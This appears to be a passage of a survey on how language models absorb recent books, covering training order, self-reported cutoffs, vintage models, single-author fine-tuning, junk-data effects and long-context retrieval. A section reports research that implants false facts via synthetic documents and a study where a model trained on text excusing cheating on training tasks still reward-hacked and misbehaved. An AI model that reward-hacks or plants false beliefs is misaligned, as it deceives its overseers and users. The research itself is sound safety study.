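D is the starting gap between the log probabilities of the rival answer and the new answer. G is the total size of the first gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the weights, and A is a constant fitted to the results. The chronological models sometimes started with a larger gap, but on average they closed it about 2.5 times as fast.

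Shuffling the older records and putting only the recent ones in order preserved most of both advantages. The model could answer dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. It also forgot less and needed 16% to 44% fewer steps for an update than a model trained on the same records in random order.

They then trained Gemma 2 9B, a model already trained on real text, further on a similar mixture. Its accuracy on undated questions rose from 42% to 98%. Part of that gain must come from the records themselves rather than their order, because the 42% was measured before any of this training. The effect of order is clearer in later updates, which took 1.8 times as many steps for a version trained on the same records in random order.

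Ordering the library by publication date would only roughly follow the order of events, because a history published in 2026 may spend most of its pages on 1950. It would be better to state the dates clearly in the rewritten texts, train on older material in random order, and leave accounts of the current situation until the end.

### What a model can report about its own cutoff

An updated model may still give an old date when someone asks how recent its knowledge is. Pęzik and colleagues found this mistake in many models besides Grok 4 and GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, nine months before its declared cutoff, and Claude 3 Opus gave 2021 instead of August 2023. No model with a declared cutoff gave a later date in their comparison.

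A model has no record of when its training ended, so when asked, it predicts an answer as it would for any other question. That answer could be too early because the training data has little about the last few months before the cutoff, and because the web contains many statements about the cutoffs of older chatbots. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its answer may have come from such statements. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that post-training may also have made the model too cautious about what it claims to know.

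Post-training can also teach a model to decline questions about recent events, so whether it answers is a poor guide to its knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of questions about events after the measured cutoff, while Gemma 3 4B declined only 13%. Continued pretraining may weaken this tendency. Mistral Small 3.2 declined nearly all questions about 2025, while a version with continued pretraining attempted many more but got full marks on just 20 of 252. A developer who updates a model should therefore measure its new cutoff with dated questions and state the date in the system prompt.

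### Whether a model believes what it learned

A model might repeat a sentence from its training without treating it as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this by implanting false facts. For each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

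They counted a fact as deeply believed if the model used it in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents true statements. One task for the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F was to write code for a smart oven. They challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text based on the fact, and having another model argue against the fact for four turns. They also trained classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the implanted falsehoods from true statements using the numbers inside a smaller Llama model.

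| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Survived questioning; probes could not detect it |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually survived; probes missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually survived; probes detected it |
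| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under challenge; probes detected it |

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. More plausible facts were much more stable. In Qwen 3 32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference, even when the researchers told the model to look for contradictions.

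This matters for recent books because most of their new claims concern events after the cutoff, and claims of that kind were the easiest to implant. If the Kelmouth history gave the wrong date for the last ferry, a model that learned the date would have little earlier training to contradict it. But a single book is far weaker evidence than 40,000 documents about one fact. The experiment shows the effect of intensive training, and training on a library rewritten 50 times would still be far less intensive.

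Models are also less likely to abandon a false fact when they have been trained on it than when it is only in their prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether they were sure of an answer and then told them that authoritative sources disagreed. Models trained on a single false fact defended it more often than models that had the fact only in their prompt, including some trained to accept such facts. However, training on one false fact also made models worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones.

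Values may be harder to implant than facts. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a model was trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on training tasks as compatible with good conduct. The model still misbehaved in other ways when it learned to cheat.

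## Models trained on one period, one author or one kind of text

It is hard to tell what new text contributes to a model that has already trained on trillions of other tokens. The contribution is easier to see when a model trains on only one kind of text. Researchers have trained models from scratch on writing from before 1931, and have fine-tuned ordinary models on a single novelist's works or on short social media posts. The results suggest that a corpus supplies facts, a style and a set of likely opinions together, and that a million tokens of one kind of text can change how a small model reasons.

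### A model trained on text from before 1931

A vintage model is trained only on text written before a chosen historical date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because American copyright has expired on works from before then. They also trained a twin on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation, so the corpus is the only intended difference between the two models.

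The web-trained twin had higher average scores on standard tests, but its lead on knowledge questions fell by roughly half when the researchers removed those that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy. Those skills apparently depend little on which large body of prose a model trains on, while knowledge depends heavily on what the corpus covers.

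Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from the range of subjects in the old texts and from transcription errors. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the scanned pages into text. They report that, in controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary OCR output achieved only 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Both figures are averages over 63 tests, and the researchers do not explain in the announcement exactly how they calculate learning efficiency.

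Bad scans may do so much damage because the loss formula counts a garbled token as much as a correct one, so part of the training goes into predicting misprints. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "green" became "^reen" and stray symbols appeared inside other words. Newer OCR systems built on language models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. The library of 1,000 recent books should largely avoid these problems if the developer has the publishers' digital files. A developer who scans printed copies should check the transcription before spending money on rewriting or training.

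The researchers also tested the vintage models on programming. There were no programming languages in 1930, so a vintage model can't have learned Python from its corpus unless later text was included by mistake. The researchers put a few example Python functions in the prompt and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, but they slowly improved with more training computation.

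The models' correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models can therefore apply some of their skill at continuing patterns to a subject their training text never mentions, but so far this does not replace training on code.

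### Why later facts leak in

Keeping later text out of a corpus is hard. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could answer a question about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, which date from after 1932. The 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

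*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. The model nevertheless produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The paper traces both leaks to long-running series. The catalogue can date every volume in a series by the year the series began, so later text can end up in the training data.

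The researchers measured how common such leaks are by asking several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. To meet the strict score, an answer had to give the correct year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed score required only the additional information.

| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Before the cutoff, relaxed | After the cutoff, strict | After the cutoff, relaxed |
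|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie before post-training | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie as an assistant | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM before post-training | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM as an assistant | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The low rates after the cutoff are encouraging, but they partly reflect the models' poor recall in general. If a model can describe only a fifth of the events that its corpus should cover, it may also fail to describe most of the later events that leaked in. Post-training raised talkie's strict score on old events from 2.9% to 34.5%. It used far too little text to teach so much history, so most of that gain probably came from learning to answer questions, as in the experiments with invented biographies.

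A corpus can also end much earlier than its label suggests. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a model on Chinese books written before 1840, the conventional start of modern Chinese history. Few of the digital files carried dates, so Liu initially used software to date each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The software mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. The resulting corpus contained twentieth-century books but hardly any other text from after 1644.

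Liu then had a language model date the books from their titles and opening lines, deleted passages that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars, and trained a new model. The first model explained "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century term for a train, as "what is now called a train", while the second attributed the name to the force of fire.

To check the new cutoff, Liu measured how well the model predicted year-by-year histories compiled after 1840. Liu divided the model's bits per character, a form of next-token loss, by a modern model's. This ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. It rose gradually from a low in the 1770s, with no jump in 1840. The court records that supplied much of the later material stopped in 1820, so the model had little text about the last 20 years before its official cutoff. The news tests of Grok 4 and other assistants suggested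 that modern models have the same problem. In both cases, the useful cutoff depends on how much text covers each year.

### Recognizing period prose and writing it

A vintage model can fail a modern test because of the test's wording as well as its subject. Luo and colleagues showed this with HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed scenes that depended on modern topics, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of the remaining ones in 1800s prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

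| Model | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, a modern model | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on the web | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |

Removing the modern topics had barely changed any model's score, but the new wording cut Qwen's lead over TypewriterLM from 30 points to 14. The comparison is inexact, because the rewritten set contained only 2,048 of the 5,362 remaining scenes. Still, the smaller lead supports the suspicion that fiction lowered the Norwegian models' scores partly because the tests did not resemble novels.

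*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can represent the past on its own terms. The benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as a Theosophical magazine of 1903 or an American encyclopedia of 1897. Nearly all the reference answers come from the texts. Some questions ask for a missing sentence or phrase, others ask for a new passage that fits the context, and others test knowledge or inference.

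The first scoring method compares the probability that a model gives to the authentic answer with the probabilities it gives to several wrong or anachronistic ones. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model gave the authentic answer the highest probability.

| Model | Missing text | Passages for a context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie before post-training | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
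| Its web-trained twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, further trained on period books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

The twins give the most informative comparison because they differ only in their corpus. The vintage model led on every kind of question, including knowledge, where it had trailed on modern tests. Its overall Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, was only slightly better, at 0.157 against 0.163 (lower is better).

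The results for Qwen are particularly relevant to the library. Underwood and colleagues continued its training on 14.6 million tokens from 119 old books, about an eighth of the library's size. Its score for missing text rose from 8.6 to 36.2, almost level with talkie, while its score for knowledge and inference fell slightly. Training on a modest number of books changed which wording the model predicted but did not give it more usable knowledge of the period.

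In the second method, the models write their own answers, and judges from the Claude family compare these with authentic answers and with weaker ones. The two methods produce different scales, so scores in the next table can't be compared with those in the previous one.

| Model | Missing text | Passages for a context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie as an assistant | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
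| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

GPT-6 Astra beat talkie by a wide margin on everything, even though most of its training text is presumably modern. It was also better at matching the style of a particular year, which suggests that training on old text does not by itself teach a model to distinguish the 1840s from the 1920s. A separate program that estimated the date of each answer placed talkie's answers an average of 12.6 years too late, compared with 4 years for GPT-6 Astra.

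This result doesn't show that modern text is better preparation for writing like a Victorian, because GPT-6 Astra can also reason at length before it answers and has had much more extensive post-training. Underwood and colleagues did not give the free-writing test to talkie's twin, which would have isolated the effect of the corpus. The commercial models' answers are also still recognizable as imitations. The best model scored 71.7 on the scale for writing in context, where authentic passages would average 90. The researchers found dialogue with too many "thees" and "thous", and female characters who were exaggeratedly pious.

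### Period values and modern manners

Models trained on old texts can also reproduce the prejudices in those texts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish writing from before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", both models tested continued it in the style of a newspaper column. The smaller one produced the hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper, and the larger one invented contradictory population figures. When the prompt was a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice that didn't mention ethnicity.

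So the model had learned the period's prejudice and reproduced it when a prompt named the topic. Two samples can't establish how often this would happen with other prompts. *Wieszcz-XIX* argues against suppressing such output, because a cleaned-up model would be less useful to historians. That is reasonable for a research tool but would be a poor policy for a general assistant.

A vintage model's answers are an unreliable guide to the opinions of its time. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes a study in which people question talkie and then predict its moral verdicts on 12 situations. The study scores each prediction against a single answer collected beforehand. A model can give different answers when asked again, so one answer is weak evidence even of the model's own tendencies. The corpus is also a biased sample of society. Underwood and colleagues point out that published writing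 mostly reflects the experience of elites, so a model trained on it can't represent people chosen at random from the streets of 1850.

Post-training makes the problem worse by mixing in modern expectations. Levine and colleagues took care to avoid this at first by fine-tuning talkie on prompts and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge which of talkie's answers followed instructions better, and trained talkie to favour those answers. Finally, they fine-tuned it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

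Claude's average rating of talkie's answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The process also taught the earlier version to write in listicles, the numbered articles common on the modern web. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI system inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. Listicles are easy to notice, but a shift in attitudes would be much harder to detect, because nobody has a reliable record of what an assistant from 1930 should say.

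Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM. Every word in a training answer had to come from a particular passage written before 1914, apart from common function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. A version of TypewriterLM then learned to write questions for many more answers.

In a comparison on 376 prompts, a modern judge preferred TypewriterLM's answers 46.5% of the time over those of GPT-1900, a vintage model trained on answers that modern AI wrote freely. With so few prompts, that is close to a tie. But TypewriterLM is more than twice as large, so the stricter method may have hurt its answers more than the near-tie suggests. The method also leaves some modern influence, because a modern model helped select which questions and answers to keep. Researchers studying a period's values should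 therefore compare the assistant with the model before post-training, using the same questions phrased as text to continue.

### Fine-tuning on one author

Training on a single author is much narrower and costs much less. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether AI could imitate distinguished writers as well as trained human writers. They recruited 28 people from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main graduate degree in creative writing. These writers and the AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a particular author.

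In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt as the human writers. It contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. The second condition used only GPT-4o, with a separate version fine-tuned on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The researchers cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. They then trained the model to produce the original excerpt from the description, the author's name and a word count. They left out the excerpts that the test was based on.

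The MFA writers and 516 other college-educated readers compared human and AI passages without being told which was which. They chose the one closer to the author's style or the better-written one. The study reports its results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds ratio is:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

Squaring makes a preference look larger than it is. An odds ratio of 8.16 means readers chose the AI passage 74% of the time. The table shows each ratio as the percentage of choices that went to AI.

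| Readers | Prompted AI, style | Prompted AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, style | Fine-tuned AI, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| Other readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI writing, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained part of the experts' dislike of detectable AI text before fine-tuning, but no measurable part of it afterwards.

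The number of judgments is large, but the fine-tuned models produced only 30 passages, one per author. A few unusually good passages can't explain the result, since judges chose the AI's passage for quality more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors. A more serious limitation is that the study didn't compare these models with models fine-tuned on other literature. Any collection of good novels might have removed GPT-4o's usual clichés and won over many readers, so it is hard to say how much of the gain in quality came from the particular author. The gain in closeness to the author's style is more likely to need the author's own books.

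The task also gave the AI one advantage, because the fine-tuned model had been trained to turn content descriptions into excerpts and the description supplied the events of the passage. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can write a given scene well, but not whether it can invent a plot and sustain it over 90,000 words.

Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. More training text did not improve results within this range. At the study's price of $25 per million training tokens, plus $3 for the writing, even the lowest cost covered about 880,000 training tokens, or about seven books from the library. The results therefore don't establish what a model would learn from the Kelmouth history alone, though they suggest that learning a style takes far less text than learning to recall facts reliably.

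### Fine-tuning on junk posts

A small amount of text can also make a model worse. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on posts from Twitter (now X). They defined junk posts in two ways. Under the first, based on engagement, junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, while the comparison posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none. For the second, GPT-4o mini picked out sensational or superficial posts, and its choices agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

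In the engagement experiment, each training set contained about 1.2 million tokens, as much text as ten of the library's books. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same 5,000 examples of following instructions. The table shows how Llama 3 8B performed with different proportions of junk, as defined by engagement. In the reasoning test, the model answers school science questions step by step. In the other test, it has to find and combine information in a long text.

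| Training posts | Reasoning | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on posts without junk lowered the original model's reasoning score by 5 points, so training on any of these posts did some harm. Junk lowered the score by another 15 points. Under the second definition of junk, the model trained only on junk scored 67.7, but replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts brought the score back up to 77.6. The effect of the amount of junk therefore depended on how junk was defined.

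The model gave an answer with no reasoning in more than 70% of its failures, and in 84% after training on popular short posts. We would roughly expect this from training on text whose writers rarely explain themselves. But the posts' length explains only part of the effect. Reasoning fell by 16.6 points relative to the comparison group when the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, and by 10.0 points when they selected by length alone.

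The decline was hard to reverse. Fine-tuning on 50,000 instruction examples instead of 5,000 still left the reasoning score 17.3 points below the original model's and the long-text score 9 points below. But the damage was "lasting" only in the sense that it persisted after modest remedies. The researchers tried at most 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text, which is tiny by pretraining standards. A developer with more and better data might repair much more of the damage.

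The personality results deserve more caution. The model's score for psychopathy on a personality test was 2.2 before training, 39.7 after the comparison posts and 75.7 after junk. Under the second definition of junk, it was 9.3 with 80% junk and 25.8 with none, so more junk did not consistently raise the score. The personality scores come from choices in imagined scenarios, and the paper reports these detailed results for only one model. The evidence for skipped reasoning is stronger, because the reasoning scores fall consistently and the written answers show what went wrong.

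Text equivalent to ten books did this damage when the model trained on nothing else. Books are much longer and more coherent than these posts, but a library of 1,000 light novels could still make a model less likely to work through a problem step by step. As with forgetting, mixing in other text should help, especially worked solutions.

### Inferring the writer from the text

One proposed mechanism could account for several of these effects. To predict text well, a model has to use clues about who is writing, when and for what purpose. Its prediction can then behave like an average over possible sources:

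p(next token | prompt) = Σ p(source | prompt) · p(next token | source, prompt), summed over kinds of source

Suppose the start of a prompt suggests a 1% chance that its writer lived in the nineteenth century, and the next sentence contains an archaic bird name that is 20 times as common in nineteenth-century writing as in modern writing. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to about 17%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises it to 80%, and a third to 99%. From then on, the most probable continuation is nineteenth-century prose, even on subjects unrelated to birds.

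Fine-tuning could have a similar effect through the weights. A model trained to use archaic bird names could lower its loss in at least two ways. It could learn a narrow rule about birds, or it could become more likely to write as a nineteenth-century author in general. Both changes would fit the training examples, which are only about birds. The general change may be easier if the model already has a well-developed representation of nineteenth-century writing.

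In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on archaic bird names made it answer as if it were in the nineteenth century. Bird names do not describe the period's inventions, politics or customs, so any such details in the answers must have come from pretraining. This makes the result better evidence for the mechanism than a model that copies the style of its training text.

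Chronologic provides evidence that prompts work this way. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong historical contexts, its score for writing passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so the description of the source was guiding what it wrote. The larger Polish model's switch from a column of population figures to a birth notice fits this explanation.

The other fine-tuning results are less decisive. A model trained on short posts might skip its reasoning because it has inferred that the writer is careless, or because training made it more likely to end an answer after a few words. The imitation of novelists could also be limited to vocabulary and rhythm, since Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test whether the models' opinions or answers to ordinary questions changed. A good test would look for features that never appear in the training text, as the bird-name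 experiment does.

The mechanism also suggests that a developer might limit unwanted changes by stating the date or author in each training prompt. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on just 340 examples from 160 books, spread evenly over the decades from 1831 to 1930. The average error in the apparent date of its writing fell from 27.5 years to 2.9, so it had learned to vary its style with the date in the question. However, its score for supplying missing text also fell, from 65.6 to 38.9. Chakrabarty and colleagues named the author in every training prompt.

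Labels like these let the model connect a style with a particular source instead of adopting it everywhere. A developer could therefore put the title, author and date before each passage from the library. The 1,000 books have many different authors, so the model should be unlikely to adopt any one author's voice. They do share a recent date, and a model might usefully infer from them that the current year is at least 2026. To check for unwanted changes, the developer could ask the model the same practical questions before and after training, on subjects the books never mention.

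## Reading whole books at the time of use

Giving a model books when someone asks a question avoids the lasting side effects of training, but it is hard to get the right text into the prompt and to get the model to use it. In recent tests, the better systems correctly answered roughly 70% to 80% of questions about a novel when the whole book was in the prompt, and somewhat fewer when they searched the book instead. But models still fail most tasks that require them to apply a whole body of unfamiliar knowledge.

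### How a model uses a book in its prompt

Each layer of a model calculates three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To predict the next token, the model compares the latest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. This mechanism, attention, turns the comparisons into weights:

weight on token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ / √d), summed over all tokens i so far

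Here q is the query, each k is a key, and d is the length of the lists. The weights add up to 1, and the layer uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Suppose the Kelmouth history is in the prompt and the model has begun its answer with "The last ferry left on 9". The match with the sentence in the book can put a large weight on "July", which makes "July" the most probable next token.

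The amount of computation grows quickly with length because the model has to compare every token with every earlier one. A book of 120,000 tokens has about 7.2 billion pairs to compare, and eight books have 461 billion, or 64 times as many. The model repeats these comparisons many times in each layer. The rest of the calculation grows only in proportion to length, and some newer designs skip most of the comparisons, at the risk of missing something relevant. The software also has to store the keys and values. A model with 80 layers that keeps 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer needs about 39 gigabytes for one book and 315 for eight.

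Length also dilutes attention. Suppose one token is relevant and its score, the exponent in the formula, is 10 higher than that of every other token. Among 5,000 tokens, the relevant token gets 82% of the weight. In a whole book it gets 16%, and in eight books only 2%. To keep 82% in eight books, its score would have to be about 15 higher than the others instead of 10. Real models have many sets of attention weights and can learn larger score differences, so training can counteract this tendency.

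When the session ends, the software can delete the stored keys and values. Some providers keep them for a while so that a second question about the same book costs less. Once they are deleted, the model has to process all 120,000 tokens again to answer another question about Kelmouth, even if it has already answered fifty.

### Searching for the right passages

Retrieval shortens the prompt by selecting passages first. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, used a simple version with passages of 512 tokens. The Kelmouth history would produce about 235 of them, and the library of 1,000 books about 234,000. A small model converted each passage and each question into a list of numbers, and the software put the three passages that best matched the question into the prompt. A common measure of the match is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

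similarity = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

The model then receives 1,536 tokens, or 1.3% of the history. Splitting can separate a passage from the context needed to understand it, as when a passage begins "It carried eleven passengers that evening" and the word "ferry" is in the passage before. The search can also return the wrong passage. A question about why young people left Kelmouth may match a passage on school closures better than the one on the ferry, and the model can't correct this because it never receives the rest of the book.

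In agentic search, the model writes its own queries and decides after each result whether to search again. It might first search for the ferry's closure, find a mention of a new road bridge, and then search for the bridge. Du and colleagues allowed up to eight searches per question, with the same passages and index as before.

### Whole novels against search

SagaScale has 1,124 questions about 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens, about twice the length of a book in the library. A language model wrote the questions using Wikipedia plot summaries, which the tested models did not receive. Du and colleagues removed every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book. They checked 100 of the remaining questions by hand and found 95 fully correct.

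The table shows six of the 12 models tested. If a novel did not fit in a model's context window, the whole-book method scored zero on the questions about that novel.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Simple retrieval | Agentic search | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 1 million | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
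| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 million | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 200,000 | 47.6% | 64.8% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 128,000 | 48.8% | 40.3% | 7.8% |

On novels that fitted in the context window, giving models the whole book beat simple retrieval by an average of 10.9 points and agentic search by 4.4. The advantage was much larger for the three strongest long-context models in the table, but GPT-4.1 mini gained nothing from having the whole book.

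With simple retrieval, every model scored between 43.5% and 52.3%, because the search determined most of the results. On two-thirds of the questions, either all the models were right or all were wrong. Agentic search removed much of this bottleneck. At least one model using it solved 72.6% of the questions that no model had solved with simple retrieval. Its results depend more on the model, though. Models that tended to give wrong answers instead of reporting that they lacked the information did worse with it, probably because they stopped searching too soon.

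A later comparison, *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), used 4,708 questions from four collections, including SagaScale. Its agents could search by meaning or by exact keyword, and could open any range of lines. The context window was small, at most 20,000 tokens for the models trained in the study, so an agent had to write notes as it went. When the window filled up, the software kept the notes and deleted older material, so the agent lost any earlier findings it hadn't written down.

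| System | Correct answers | Cost of all 4,708 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, whole book | 74.3% | $1,270 |
| GLM-5.3, searching | 69.3% | $448 |
| Qwen3 8B, searching, after training | 67.8% | $48 |
| Qwen3 8B, searching, before training | 36.9% | $37 |

Reading the whole book again scored highest, but an open model about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3 came within 6.5 points and cost one cent per question instead of 27. Zhang and colleagues had to train it first, by fine-tuning it on about 6,000 example searches with useful notes added afterwards and then using reinforcement learning. Without such training, even strong models rarely wrote useful notes. GPT-5.5 wrote none and scored 13.1%, although most of its failures were answers in the wrong format. Correcting for format raised its score to 57.1%, about the same as its 56.7% with whole books.

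GLM-5.3 scored five points lower when it searched the books instead of reading them whole. More than half of that loss came from NovelHopQA, which requires a model to combine evidence from several parts of a novel. Its score there fell from 75.8% to 43.4%. On NovelQA, the largest collection, it scored 72% either way. Reading the whole book therefore seems worthwhile mainly for questions that connect distant passages.

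### Applying unfamiliar knowledge

Most of these questions can be answered in a few words. But a user might want the model to apply what a recent book contains, such as a new tax code or the rules of a game. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with CL-bench, which has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Experts spent an average of 20 hours on each context. They invented some of the material, such as the laws of a fictional country, altered other material from real sources, and took the rest from obscure or very recent documents. The average input was only 10,400 tokens, so the tasks test the use of new knowledge more than the ability to handle long inputs.

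Without the supplied text, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7%. Nearly all of that success must have come from the text.

Tasks have an average of 16.6 requirements, and an answer fails if it misses even one. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements, independently of the others, would pass only 24% of the time. A score of 23.7% could therefore come from answers that meet most of their requirements.

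Many of the errors would still matter in practice. One task was to arrange a drone delivery using a software manual in the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro correctly rejected a function that did not exist but left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something relevant in the context, 62% misapplied something, and some did both. Models did best where the text stated the rules outright. They averaged only 11.8% on tasks that required them to work out a pattern from data or operate in a simulated environment.

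Progress has been slow among the models with published scores. In a September 2026 comparison, the best of six open or Chinese models, Hy4-preview, solved 27.6%. That comparison did not include the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

It comes from the AllSpark Team's *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), which also shows that training can improve this skill. The team collected 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, company filings and technical standards. Another model renamed the people and organisations in them, changed the numbers and wrote questions. A "teacher" model then answered each question with and without the document. The team kept a question only if the teacher met at least 60% of its requirements with the document and at most 30% without it, and if the gap between the two scores was at least 40 percentage points.

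Changing the names and numbers mattered because a model may already have trained on a public document. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing the text. After the standard was rewritten, the model scored close to zero without the text, because what it had learned no longer matched the new version.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters, on 9,625 of the teacher's answers raised its CL-bench score from 13.7% to 22.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 24.6%, slightly above the teacher's 23.9%. The model lost little stored knowledge. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall without any text, fell from 20.9 to 18.7 after fine-tuning and recovered to 20.4 after reinforcement learning. The remaining 0.5-point difference could easily be chance. A developer with the library could therefore use training for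 a different purpose, to make the model better at using whatever books it later receives.

### What extra length does to accuracy

Models usually score lower on longer inputs, but longer documents also tend to raise harder questions. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) separated length from difficulty by keeping the task the same and adding irrelevant text. One test hid a sentence of writing advice from a college classmate among essays and asked the model for that advice. Accuracy fell with length in all the experiments, across 18 models. It fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence shared less wording, or when the text included similar but wrong answers, such as advice from a professor. Chroma sells retrieval software and so benefits from doubts about long prompts, but the design was sound for the models of that time.

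Models differ considerably in how well they find and use facts in long texts. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, planted invented facts in Balzac's novels and asked models about them, with inputs up to each model's length limit. At a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 99% of the facts and drew the right inference from them 98% of the time. At 175,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 68% and drew the right inference 48% of the time.

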